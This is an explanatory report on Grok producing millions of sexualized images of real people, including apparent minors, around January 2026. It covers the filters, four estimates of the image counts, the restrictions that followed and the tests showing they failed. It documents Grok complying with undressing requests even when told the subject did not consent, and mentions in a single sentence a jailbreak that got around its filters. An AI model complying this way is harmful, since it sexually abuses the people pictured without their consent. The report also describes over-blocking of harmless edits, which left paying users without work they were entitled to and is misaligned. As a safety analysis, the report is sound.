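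In April 2026, Grok image edits that had worked before started to fail with the message "Content Moderated." PiunikaWeb (2026) reported, from complaints on Reddit, that the block affected harmless prompts as well as explicit ones. Users could still make new pictures but could not alter existing ones, and some had paid $30 for three months of access to the image tools. The block later eased, though not everywhere. The pattern suggests that Grok had a separate or stricter check for edits, but the company's published material does not confirm this.

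Neither OpenAI's system card nor the Grok 4.6 card gives a false alarm rate for images. Without one, a high catch rate is hard to interpret, since a filter that blocked everything would catch 100%.

### Why clothed images are the hardest

Software can check a picture for nudity, but no comparable visual mark identifies a sexualized picture of a clothed person. The same bikini may be unremarkable in a swimwear advertisement and humiliating when someone adds it to a colleague's staff photograph. An output filter that receives only the finished picture can't distinguish the two, because it needs information about what the original photograph showed, who asked for the change, and whether the person pictured agreed.

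Many sexualized edits involve no nudity. Of the abusive requests on X that Fontana and colleagues sorted, 54.1% were to put the person in a sexualized outfit and 42.2% were to remove clothing or increase nudity (the categories could overlap). A nudity detector would have found little in most of the 58% outside that second group. Users also often make a series of small changes, so a filter that checks each instruction separately may approve every step toward a picture it would have blocked if requested outright. Fontana and colleagues therefore recommend safeguards that check the whole conversation.

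Their own method shows how difficult detection is even with that extra information. They ran Qwen3.5, a publicly available AI model that handles text and images, on 50,041 conversations in which Grok had made a picture. The model had the user's words and the pictures from before and after the edit. It flagged 2,643 conversations as sexualized edits of real people, but after human annotation the researchers counted only about 1,500. More than two in five flags were false alarms, and the model wrongly flagged roughly 2.4% of the harmless conversations. That is more than twice the false alarm rate in the invented example, even though this model did not have to answer while a user waited.

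A developer can avoid some of these judgments with a blunter rule. In January 2026, xAI said it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis," according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Software can apply a rule about visible clothing more consistently than one about "sexual context." But such a rule also stops a swimwear shop from editing pictures of its own models, and it doesn't cover images of fully clothed people in degrading poses.

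Filtering sexual pictures is harder for Grok because it permits some of them. xAI chose to offer a "spicy" setting, so its filters have to separate permitted sexual pictures from forbidden ones, while a company that forbids them all can block anything that looks doubtful. Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford University, told Business Insider that a company without a hard line will have "a more complex problem with more gray areas."

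### Limits by account and place

Developers can also restrict who can use a feature, regardless of what they request. A paywall reduces the number of users and links accounts to payments, which may deter some people and helps investigators identify others. But paying does not make someone less likely to abuse the tool. Lefkowitz (2026), whose audit of 43 incidents Fontana and colleagues cite, argued that charging for Grok's image generation earned money from the feature without addressing the underlying risk.

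Age limits depend on how the company learns a user's age. In January 2026, Common Sense Media (2026), an American organization that reviews technology for families, found that Grok's website did not check ages. The mobile app asked new users for their age, but they could lie, and Grok did not use other clues, such as the content of conversations, to identify teenagers.

A geoblock restricts a feature in certain places, usually because the law there forbids the result. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that after the January changes, X blocked edits of real people in revealing clothing worldwide but blocked newly generated pictures of that kind only where they were illegal. The software has to infer a user's location and can get it wrong. A geoblock on generation also does not keep the pictures out of a country, because people there can still see on X what someone made where the feature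 is available.

### Removal after a report

Once a picture is public, the remaining safeguard is to take it down. In *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (May 2026), xAI promised to remove, within 48 hours of a valid request, intimate images that break its policy, and to tell the person who made the request the outcome. The process covers AI-made and AI-altered pictures, and people can use it without a Grok account.

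Removal on request depends on the person pictured finding the image first, which is unlikely if a stranger made it privately in the Grok app. An image on X is easier to find, but it can spread widely in the 48 hours allowed for removal, and removing one post does not remove screenshots. A platform can add the image's hash to a list and block exact or near copies, but the next edit of the same photograph may have a different hash.

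In January 2026, X's safety account, X Safety, wrote that the company removes illegal content from the network, including CSAM, and permanently suspends the accounts responsible, Ars Technica reported. But when a user tags Grok to request a picture, the Grok account posts it. A programmer quoted in the same story pointed out that users could not delete these pictures themselves, even if they had not meant to create them.

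An earlier experiment suggests that X's reporting system was unreliable before Grok could edit photographs. Fontana and colleagues describe an audit in which Qiwei and colleagues (2024) reported images on X. X quickly removed the images reported as copyright violations, but in three weeks it removed none of those reported as nonconsensual sexual content.

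## What was measured in December 2025 and January 2026

Three organizations and one independent researcher counted the sexualized images that Grok posted on X around New Year. Their headline results range from 41% to 85% of Grok's pictures, mostly because they counted different things. Three of the four got nearly the same result for images of women.

### How the requests spread

Just before midnight on New Year's Eve, Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photograph of herself in a red dress, in bed with her cat. The next day she saw that other users were asking Grok to put her in a bikini. She assumed Grok would refuse, but nearly naked pictures of her were soon circulating on X, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026). When she protested publicly, other users asked for even more explicit ones.

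On December 31, days after X introduced its editing button, Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. The @Grok account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before those posts and more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many, in the nine days from December 31 to January 8, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) in The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. Output rose to nearly 600,000 images a day, according to a caption in The New York Times' *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*. Musk's posts probably contributed to the surge, but the timing can't show how much, since the button was new and users could copy one another's requests.

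Reuters watched public requests to Grok for ten minutes around midday, New York time, on January 2. It found 102 attempts to edit images to put people in bikinis, most aimed at young women. Grok fully complied at least 21 times and partly complied another seven. Most of the requests had disappeared from X within 90 minutes.

People usually called on Grok in reply to someone else's post. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the nonprofit AI Forensics, examined 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok between December 25 and January 1. At least a quarter asked for an image. Of all the mentions, 95.3% were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies, the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. The figures for replies cover every kind of request, including fact-checks, so the share for image edits could be different.

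Chan (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* that Britain's top technology official was demanding action from X by January 6. X limited the account's image generation to paying subscribers on the night of January 8–9, which is when two of the four counts end.

### The four counts

News reports most often quote an estimate of three million sexualized images in 11 days, from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online hate and disinformation. CCDH used AI and manual review to classify a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok had posted publicly, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026). Its definition of a sexualized image, quoted in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, covers photorealistic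 images showing sexual fluids, people in sexual positions, or people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing.

Conger and colleagues published their count on the same day, January 22. They used data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X, and ran 525,000 of Grok's images through two AI models, one to detect women and the other to classify images as sexual or not. The reporters then checked a selection by hand. They counted only sexualized images of women and described the estimate as conservative.

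On January 2, Bouchaud collected 20,000 images for the first count, all made by Grok, for about 8,500 users. He did not filter the images by content, and he used Gemini, Google's AI model, to classify whether each one showed a person, how old the person looked, and whether the person was in "minimal attire," such as underwear or a bikini.

Genevieve Oh, who researches social media and deepfakes, analyzed the images that @Grok posted over 24 hours on January 5 and 6. She counted about 6,700 an hour that were sexually suggestive or "nudifying," according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). They made up 85% of Grok's images, TechSpot reported.

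| Count | Dates | Images examined | Who or what classified them | What counted | Result | Apparent minors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CCDH | December 29–January 8 | Random sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million | AI tool and manual review | Photorealistic people in sexual positions, underwear, swimwear or similar clothing; sexual fluids | 65%, or about 3.0 million | 101 sexualized images (0.5%), or about 23,000 in total |
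| AI Forensics (Bouchaud) | December 25–January 1 | 20,000, with no content filter | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with a hand check of 100 | People in minimal attire | 53% | 2% looked 18 or younger; 30 images (0.15%) showed minors in minimal attire |
| The New York Times (Conger and colleagues) | December 31–January 8, using images from January 1–7 | 525,000 of more than 4.4 million | Two AI models, with a selection checked by hand | Sexualized images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million | No separate figure |
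| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours on January 5–6 | Images that @Grok posted in that time | Oh | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | 85%, or about 6,700 an hour | No separate figure |

Holyrood, a Scottish political magazine, gives January 8 as the end of CCDH's period, which is consistent with eleven days starting on December 29. Some other reports give January 9.

### Why the results differ

CCDH's 65% covers men, women and children, while the Times' 41% covers only women. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reported that almost two million of CCDH's three million images showed women. Those images made up about 43% of everything Grok posted in the period. Bouchaud found people in minimal attire in 53% of his images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women, which also gives about 43%.

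Three teams, using different software and different samples, estimated that 41% to 43% of Grok's images showed sexualized or scantily dressed women. Their agreement is better evidence than any one of the totals. The match is partly luck, because Bouchaud's images come mostly from before the surge and his category ignores pose, but it would be hard to explain if one of the three classifiers had been badly wrong.

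The two large totals are also consistent. If Grok posted at its earlier average rate on December 29 and 30, those two days would add about 70,000 images to the Times' 4.4 million, for a total of roughly 4.5 million, close to the 4.6 million CCDH used.

Oh's count is harder to reconcile with the Times' total. If 6,700 images were 85% of an average hour's output, Grok was posting about 7,900 an hour, or 189,000 a day. The Times' total works out to about 490,000 a day. Oh may have seen only part of what Grok posted, or measured on a slow day. Her hourly figure also looks too low next to CCDH's total, which averages about 11,400 sexualized images an hour. Her 85% could still be right if the images she saw were typical.

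Differences in how the images were collected probably matter less. Bouchaud studied images that Grok posted in reply to users, while CCDH and the Times started from all the images Grok's account posted. These should be largely the same images, since the account makes pictures when users ask for them.

Several smaller counts from the same weeks are easy to confuse with these four. Indicator's *Grok’s mass undressing event isn’t an aberration. It’s the new normal* gives Oh's figure as 6,700 images in 24 hours, which is too low by a factor of 24. It also cites Copyleaks, an AI detection company, which found roughly one nonconsensual sexualized image a minute on December 31 in the image stream it observed. *Grok’d*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), covers 1,625 requests for abusive images from January 7. It found that 72% concerned women and 98% of those were sexualized.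 Because CIR looked only at abusive requests, its figures describe the targets of abuse but can't show how common abuse was.

The Guardian's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* (2026) reports that the trend peaked at nearly 200,000 requests on January 2. Grok did not fulfill all of them.

### How a sample becomes a total

CCDH's results, which The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces, are detailed enough to check. CCDH classified 12,995 of its 20,000 images as sexualized. To estimate the total, it assumed that the share in the sample also held for all the images Grok posted:

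estimated total = images posted × (sexualized images in sample ÷ sample size)

CCDH's published total of 3,002,712 implies that it started from about 4,621,000 posted images, since 4,621,000 × 0.64975 is about 3.0 million. The same calculation for the 101 images that appeared to show children gives about 23,300.

Another random sample of 20,000 would have contained a slightly different number of sexualized images. The usual 95% margin of error measures how much the result could vary by chance:

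margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share found in the sample and n is the sample size. For all sexualized images, p is 0.64975 and n is 20,000, so the margin is 0.66 percentage points. That is about 31,000 images when applied to all those posted, so the estimated total of sexualized images is between 2.97 and 3.03 million. The sample is large enough for this purpose, even though it is less than half of one percent of the images.

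The estimate for children is much less precise because it is based on only 101 images. Its margin of error is about 0.1 percentage points, or 4,500 images, giving a range of roughly 18,800 to 27,900. The widely repeated statement that Grok made a sexualized image of a child every 41 seconds comes from dividing the 11 days by this estimate. It has the same uncertainty, and nobody observed images appearing at that pace.

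The margin of error formula assumes a random sample. Bouchaud did not describe his sample as random, and he cautioned against generalizing beyond the images he collected, so a margin of error for his 53% would overstate its certainty. His hand check of 100 images confirmed Gemini's results, but a check of that size can reveal only large errors, since chance alone could move the share by about 10 points either way.

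### What the margin of error leaves out

The margin of error covers only chance in which images were sampled. Mistakes in classifying them could matter much more. *Industrial-Scale Abuse* (2026), an article on an AI news site, reports that CCDH's classifier had an F1 score of 95%, which combines the share of flagged images that were sexualized with the share of sexualized images that the classifier flagged.

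If all the classifier's errors were false alarms, a score of 95% would mean that about 90% of its flags were correct, and the true total would be about 2.7 million. If they were all misses, the true total would be about 3.3 million. In practice the two kinds of error partly cancel out, and CCDH's manual review may have corrected some. Even so, the possible error from classification is about ten times the margin of error from sampling.

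CCDH's definition of "sexualized" also covers images in which Grok did not undress anyone. If a woman asks Grok to add a sunset to her own photograph of herself in a bikini, the result counts as sexualized. So does a photorealistic picture of an invented woman in a swimsuit, made from text alone. CCDH did not examine the prompts, so it could not separate these cases from those in which a stranger used Grok to undress someone. The Independent reported that CCDH acknowledged these limits, including that some of the original photographs may already have been sexualized.

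Some reports dropped the caveat, including OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), which calls all three million images nonconsensual even though CCDH had not established this. Belanger (2026), however, warned in *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* that the total might be inflated.

There are still good reasons to think a large share of the images were nonconsensual. The requests Reuters saw were attempts to alter photographs of people, and Bouchaud found that "her," "remove" and "bikini" were common words in users' prompts. Also, in 96% of the sexualized images that Fontana and colleagues confirmed from February and March, the user referred to the person pictured as someone else. Fontana and colleagues note that this is only a proxy for consent. They applied it after selecting exchanges with an explicit request,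 so it can't be used to estimate how many of CCDH's three million images were nonconsensual.

All four counts also miss images made in private and may miss posts that users or X deleted before researchers collected them. These gaps make the counts too low, while the broad definitions make them too high as measures of abuse, and it isn't clear which effect is larger.

### Images that appeared to show minors

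CCDH and Bouchaud both judged age from appearance, so their figures for children are the least certain part of their work. CCDH's sample had 12,894 sexualized images that it did not label as showing likely children. If its software had mistaken even 1% of these for images of children, it would have produced about 129 false cases, more than the 101 that CCDH reported. Manual review presumably kept the error rate well below that, but the reviewers also had to guess ages.

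Gemini classified 2% of the images Bouchaud analyzed, or about 400, as showing someone who looked 18 or younger. This group can include 18-year-olds, who are adults, and the people in it were not necessarily sexualized. Bouchaud examined the group by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire. A few of Grok's images showed children under five.

That is 0.15% of his sample, less than a third of CCDH's 0.5%. Applied to CCDH's 4.6 million images, it would give about 6,900 images instead of 23,300. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Bouchaud studied earlier dates and counted a narrower category of images, and he and CCDH may also have distinguished teenagers from young adults differently. The evidence supports an estimate in the thousands, possibly the tens of thousands, but not a precise number.

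Many of these images may not meet a legal definition of CSAM, but Bouchaud also documented Grok carrying out a much more explicit request made under a teenager's post. CCDH found that 29 of its 101 images were still publicly accessible in posts on X on January 15, according to Holyrood. Engadget reported that even after a post came down, its image could be reached through a direct web address.

### What researchers and the companies added

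There seems to be no peer-reviewed measurement of these weeks. Fontana and colleagues, whose study has been accepted at an academic conference, wrote that as far as they knew, researchers had not yet examined this kind of abuse on a system built into a public network. They found it in about 3% of the exchanges in which Grok made an image. This figure is not comparable with CCDH's 65%, because CCDH counted revealing pictures whatever the user had asked for, while Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request about a real person. They had no comparable data from before the January restrictions and did not claim to know whether abuse had fallen.

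AI Forensics repeated its measurement, and its *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had dropped below 10% by January 13–14. The counts from around New Year therefore describe a brief peak, and extrapolating them to a whole year would greatly overstate the total.

X and xAI could answer some of the open questions from their own records, which should show whether a request included a photograph and what the user typed. Outsiders have had little access to data. Fontana and colleagues requested data from X in late 2025 under the European Union's Digital Services Act, and X refused. Marsh wrote in *Sexualized images on X* that X had also blocked research by AlgorithmWatch, where he leads technology research.

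Neither company appears to have disputed the counts in detail or published its own. When Reuters asked about sexualized images of children, xAI replied "Legacy Media Lies." On January 3, X's safety account blamed the users who had prompted Grok and did not apologize for what Grok could do, Ars Technica reported. Three days later, X's head of product said the network had just had its highest engagement ever, but did not mention the images. X and xAI did not respond to the Times. AFP received an automated reply from xAI when it asked about CCDH's findings (*Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says*, 2026).

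Reuters' *Musk says unaware of Grok generating explicit images of minors* reported that Musk said on January 14 he was not aware of any "naked underage images" made by Grok. His statement does not contradict the counts, because neither CCDH nor Bouchaud reported how many of the children were naked. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, and his appeal was still pending in January 2026. Readers who doubt CCDH because of the lawsuit can use the Times' estimate of 1.8 million images of women, which does not depend on CCDH's sample.

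### How many people, and how many New Yorkers

The counts show that Grok posted sexualized images in public on a very large scale. Even Oh's hourly figure, probably the lowest of the large estimates, is far above the average of 79 an hour that TechSpot reports for the other leading sites. Conger and colleagues compared Grok's output with Mr. Deepfakes, once among the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Neither comparison is exact, since a bikini picture made in seconds is not equivalent to a pornographic video, nor nine days of new images to a forum's archive. But the gap is so wide that Grok would probably still be far ahead under a much stricter definition of a sexualized image.

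The image counts do not establish how many people Grok's users targeted. Belanger wrote that perhaps millions were harmed, but that doesn't follow from millions of images, because one photograph can be edited many times. When Yukari complained, users made more pictures of her. Bouchaud lists five abusive requests under a single teenager's post, and Grok carried out all of them. On Mr. Deepfakes, the 43,000 videos showed 3,800 people, or about 11 videos each, though there is no reason to expect the same ratio on X. Public figures that Gemini could identify appeared in only 6% of Bouchaud's images, so most of the images probably showed ordinary users or lesser-known influencers, whom nobody has counted.

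A later count of victims doesn't settle the question either. Resemble AI, a company that sells deepfake detection, searched news reports from the first half of 2026 and found at least 15,736 victims of deepfake attacks, whatever tool was used, according to Tom's Guide's *Researchers tracked 821 deepfake attacks*. The true number is likely much higher, because most attacks don't make the news. The company also attributed 87% of 3.46 million fake files, or about 3.0 million, to Grok. That almost exactly matches CCDH's total, so it is probably the same estimate and not independent confirmation.

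None of the counts recorded where the people in the images lived. Most of the posts mentioning Grok that Bouchaud collected were in English, but many were in Spanish, Portuguese, French, Turkish and Japanese. Known targets include Yukari in Brazil and Sweden's deputy prime minister. Multiplying the total by New York City's share of X's users would assume that New Yorkers were targeted at the average rate, which nobody has measured. The company might be able to use account locations to estimate how many New Yorkers had their own posts altered, but this would miss people whose photographs someone else had posted.

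## The restrictions since January 2026 and how they held up

In January 2026, xAI restricted Grok's image features in several steps. The tightest limits applied to the @Grok account, which posts pictures in public threads on X. That account soon posted far fewer sexualized pictures, but did not stop posting them entirely. Grok's website and apps remained more permissive, and in June reporters still found sexual images of real women on the website.

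### The limit to paying users

X and xAI told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that they began responding on December 28, 2025. X started its crisis protocol, and both companies searched for pictures that broke their rules. The same day, the @Grok account posted an apology for a picture of two girls in sexualized clothing, and estimated their ages at 12 to 16. The first new technical restrictions came on January 8. The Commissioner found this delay of more than ten days too long, given how many pictures Grok may have made in the meantime.

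One of the January 8 restrictions stopped people without an X Premium subscription from generating images through @Grok. Press reports usually date it to January 9. Neither company mentioned any geographic exceptions, so the limit presumably applied in New York.

The limit did not cover the editing button on X or, as Bloomberg Government reported at the time, the separate Grok app. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that lawmakers and victims called the change "insulting" and "not effective."

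### The bar on revealing clothing

X announced the best-known restriction through its safety account on the evening of January 14. In a statement quoted by DW, it said the Grok account would no longer edit "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis." X evidently meant edits that put people into such clothing, although the literal wording covers photographs of people already wearing it. The restriction also applied to paying subscribers. Futurism quotes a version of the post in which X applied the measure "globally," which would include New York.

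That sentence named only the Grok account. Gizmodo called the post "pretty confusing" and noted that the rules differed depending on whether someone tagged @Grok or went to the Grok tab on X.

xAI later gave the Commissioner an earlier date and a broader description. It had blocked @Grok from fulfilling requests for sexualized deepfakes of identifiable people on January 8, six days before X's announcement. On January 14 it applied the same measures to Grok's private chat on X and to its website and apps, for all users.

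The earlier date is plausible, because AI Forensics found that the share of revealing pictures from @Grok had already fallen below 10% on January 13–14. X made its announcement only on the evening of January 14, so something had probably changed before then. A new filter is a simpler explanation than the paywall, which reduced the number of requests but would have lowered the share of revealing pictures only if free users had asked for them more often than subscribers did. The claim that the measures also worked on the website and apps is less plausible, because testers could still get revealing pictures there after January 14.

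### The geoblock

In the same post, X announced the geoblock on newly generated pictures of real people in revealing clothing, which applied only where such pictures are illegal. X did not name those places, according to *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Independent.

The announcement didn't make clear whether the geoblock applied in New York. The geoblock probably did not stop most bikini pictures of adults, since most American laws on intimate images cover only those that show nudity or sexual conduct.

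| In force from | Restriction | Where it applied | What it left open | In New York? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 8 | Only paying X subscribers can make or edit pictures | The @Grok account | The editing button on X, and Grok's website and apps | Yes |
| January 8 (announced January 14) | No edits that put real people in revealing clothing | The @Grok account and, according to xAI, every other version of Grok from January 14 | New pictures made from text and, in practice, many edits outside @Grok | Yes |
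| January 14 | No new pictures of real people in revealing clothing | X, in places where such pictures are illegal | All other places | X did not say, but probably not for most pictures of adults |
| By June | No pictures for free users in the Imagine tab, and fewer in ordinary chat | Grok's website and apps | Paying users | Yes, as far as is known |

The last row comes from xAI's reply to the Commissioner's preliminary findings. xAI also wrote that it had become better at recognizing and rejecting requests to remove or alter clothing, and at detecting minors in pictures. These changes may explain why Grok began refusing many harmless edits in April.

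Officials disagreed about whether the January measures were enough. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, called them "a welcome development," and Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok. But on January 26, New York Attorney General Letitia James and 34 other attorneys general wrote that the changes did not do enough to protect women and children, according to MLex's *US states demand more action from X to halt nonconsensual images* (2026).

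### Tests in January

A safeguard can fail because Grok makes a new picture that it should have refused, or because the company leaves an old one online. A request that is refused when someone tags @Grok may also succeed on the website. Reports that Grok was "still" producing sexual images often did not separate these problems, which need different remedies. Better filters, for example, do not remove pictures that are already online.

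By January 15, it was clear that the restrictions were weaker on Grok's own app and website than on X. Futurism lists reports from that day by Wired, Bellingcat and The Verge that the app and website still made photorealistic nude images of real people, including in Britain. The Washington Times (2026) cited multiple reports that even the restrictions on X were not yet fully working. AI Forensics found that people could get far more explicit pictures from the website and app than on X, including full nudity and sexual acts.

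Euronews reported that a think tank's mid-January analysis found nudity or sexual activity in an overwhelming majority of Grok's user-generated content (Desmarais, 2026). That seems to conflict with the figure of less than 10% for @Grok. The results probably differ because the think tank examined material from Grok's website or app, where the rules and the users' aims were different.

On January 19, AI Forensics was still finding pictures and videos, made with Grok Imagine, of people it suspected were minors. It reported them to French regulators. The material was still accessible, but Grok may have made it before the restrictions took effect.

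Common Sense Media used accounts for teenagers aged 13 to 17 to test the mobile app, the website and the @Grok account, and rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable." The rating also covered text chat and AI companions, so it does not measure the image safeguards alone.

Reuters ran the test with the clearest numbers. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain, six men and three women, gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed. They asked it to show the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and made up backstories in which those people had not consented. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts.

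In the first round, on January 14–16, Grok produced a sexualized picture in 45 of 55 attempts, or 82%. In 31 of those cases, the reporters had warned it that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. A filter usually has to infer whether someone consented, but here the reporters had stated that the person did not.

In the second round, on January 27–28, 29 of 43 attempts (67%) succeeded. Reuters could not determine whether xAI had changed the model or its rules, or whether the drop was random. If nothing had changed, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. That calculation assumes the attempts were independent, but some were follow-ups to earlier requests, so the evidence of improvement is weak.

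Grok described the request as inappropriate in only seven of the 24 attempts that did not produce a sexualized picture of the person. In others, it did not answer, gave a generic error or showed a different, apparently invented person. Reuters gave the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, and all three declined every time, so current safeguards could catch these requests.

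The Independent's report distinguishes the Grok chatbot, which still complied, from the public @Grok account, which no longer produced "the same flood." It does not say whether the reporters used the app, the website or the private chat on X, and it does not separate American from British results, so the test can't show whether the geoblock made a difference. xAI again responded to Reuters with "Legacy Media Lies."

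A reporter at The Verge found a similar problem using photographs of himself. According to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*, Grok removed his clothing for free in the app, in the chat interface on X and on the website. A test of one man's photographs cannot show how often Grok complied, but it shows that the measures xAI described as covering every version of Grok had gaps in at least three places. The headline suggests that the filters may have worked better for pictures of women, but Reuters' published results cannot confirm this because they give no separate rates for men and women.

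### From February to July

The @Grok account had the strictest rules, but it still made some forbidden pictures. Fontana and colleagues found sexualized edits in public conversations from February and March, after the January announcement. They counted only completed pictures, so their study does not show how often Grok refused such requests.

In April, NBC News reviewed material on X and found that Grok was still making sexualized images and short videos of real people without their consent, according to NewsX. The publicly shared pictures showed women, including public figures, in revealing or overtly sexual clothing. Like the academic study, the review could not measure how often such requests succeeded, because it did not include the ones Grok refused. X's safety team responded that the company prohibits users from making nonconsensual explicit deepfakes and "from using our tools to undress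 real people," according to a later IBTimes UK article, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

For an investigation in June, Wired's reporters went through hundreds of public links to Grok.com and found dozens of highly sexualized images and videos of famous women, made without their consent. Some were obviously artificial, and others were highly photorealistic. One of the women was Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who represents parts of the Bronx and Queens in Congress. The material was still online the week of June 12, when Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) appeared.

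Wired had documented a failure to remove these images, but the age of most of them was unclear because Grok.com hid the dates on which users made them. Some had appeared on X only days earlier. The site also kept images private by default, so the public links probably showed only a small part of what people had made.

Wired also tested some of the prompts on other companies' products. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude blocked them, while Gemini rejected one and produced a picture for another. xAI and X did not answer Wired's questions, but the images soon disappeared from Grok.com, and X removed posts linking to them for breaking its rules.

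xAI deliberately allowed some nudity on Grok.com, so a count of nude pictures on the site would include some that broke no rules. Musk had said that Grok should allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans," and Wired also found explicit videos of women who appeared to be invented. The failure to remove the images of Ocasio-Cortez and the celebrities is harder to defend because they are real people.

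The same investigation contains some of the best evidence that the restrictions worked. Researchers told Wired that the filters added since January appeared to have reduced the number of pictures that undressed real people, and fewer such pictures had appeared on X in recent months. Users on Reddit and deepfake forums were complaining about tighter moderation. These observations fit the drop that AI Forensics measured in January, although the article includes no new percentage from the researchers to compare with it.

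In July, researchers at the firm Mindgard got Grok to produce sexual and violent images with a method that had also worked on ChatGPT, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026).

### What the company has documented

X and xAI say they take all reasonable steps to keep CSAM and nonconsensual intimate images off their services. xAI told the Commissioner that it checked both requests and finished pictures before the winter surge, and that it used hash lists of known abuse images. A new picture made from an ordinary photograph would not match those lists.

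After the surge, X updated its safety team's training and issued stricter internal guidelines on January 16 and 22. It suspended accounts for repeated or egregious violations and reported some to the police. The Commissioner's report does not give totals for the suspensions or the police reports.

By March 6, X had removed 126 posts that it identified as containing CSAM or nonconsensual intimate images, based on reports from users in Canada, where it had about 8.8 million daily users. That figure can't be compared directly with the millions of sexualized pictures that researchers estimated worldwide, because X counted only reported posts that it judged to fall into those two categories, while many of the pictures in the worldwide estimates showed people in swimwear or underwear. xAI had no equivalent figure for its website and apps.

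X also told the Commissioner in March that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The Commissioner objected that X had not made clear what total had been halved. Without that total, the remaining violations could amount to hundreds of pictures or hundreds of thousands. The reduction is surprisingly small compared with AI Forensics' results, in which the share of pictures with people in minimal attire fell by more than four-fifths. X may have used a different period or a broader definition of a violation.

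The companies' privacy assessments help explain why they were unprepared. xAI had considered that people might use Grok to make sexual images for blackmail, and relied partly on limits for logged-out users. It rated the risk of occasional sexualized deepfakes as "low," and did not consider what would happen if many users made them at once. X had assessed Aurora, the older image model, but did not update its assessment to cover Grok Imagine until March 2026, eight months after xAI introduced it. In the update, X cited the December incident as evidence that its response protocol was effective, but the Commissioner disagreed.

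The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children has said that more than 90% of xAI's reports of AI-generated abuse images lacked key information and were of no use (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). If so, a large number of reports would be poor evidence that enforcement works. In July, xAI also sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualized images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*).

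The company gave its fullest public defense in November, after Virginia and Oregon sued over the images. The states allege that CSAM and nonconsensual images continue to spread, particularly on X, according to *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026). X's safety account replied that users had deliberately worked around the safeguards and that the company had "acted promptly to tighten" them. It also said that Grok Imagine's protections should block any request for explicit images of minors or real people. This promise is narrower than the January one, because "explicit" may not cover bikini pictures.

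### What was known by September 2026

When Menin wrote to the AI companies in mid-September, the Canadian investigation was still the most detailed public examination of Grok's image safeguards. In June, the Commissioner had acknowledged that the companies under investigation now used several layers of protection, but found that they had not shown these worked, and recommended suspending Grok Imagine until they could. The companies replied that a suspension was not warranted.

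The companies agreed to regular monitoring, an annual independent audit, and quarterly reports with statistics on how well the safeguards worked. They also agreed to report within three months, by about September 11, on plans for clearer warnings and better testing before new features are released. They do not appear to have published any of these statistics or audits before Menin sent her letter.

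SpaceXAI's August policy explicitly banned undressing real people, and the company released a new image model, Image 2.0, the same month. Reuters, The Verge and Mindgard had all run their tests before that release. SpaceXAI may have kept or strengthened the existing filters, but it had not published a failure rate for sexualized edits made with the new model, and no outside group seems to have measured one by September.

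## Who answers for the image, the user or the company

In 2026 xAI sued a user over sexual images he had allegedly made with Grok, while people shown in such images sued xAI. Both sides could win, because the law often holds more than one party responsible for the same harm. No court appears to have decided yet whether xAI is liable for any of the images. The rulings so far are about which court should hear the cases. (The court papers kept the names X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC after the company became SpaceXAI in July.)

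### The company's argument

The company blamed users in January 2026 and did so again in November, when Oregon and Virginia sued. Its spokesperson wrote that people who tried to make such images had deliberately broken its terms of service and were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards," according to Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*. Spelled out, the argument is roughly this:

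1. Grok makes a picture only when someone asks for one.
2. The company's rules forbid sexual images of minors and explicit images of real people without their consent, and its safeguards are designed to refuse such requests.
3. So anyone who obtains one of these images has broken the rules and deliberately got around a safeguard.
4. Whoever deliberately causes an unlawful image should answer for it.

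Therefore the user is responsible and the company is not.

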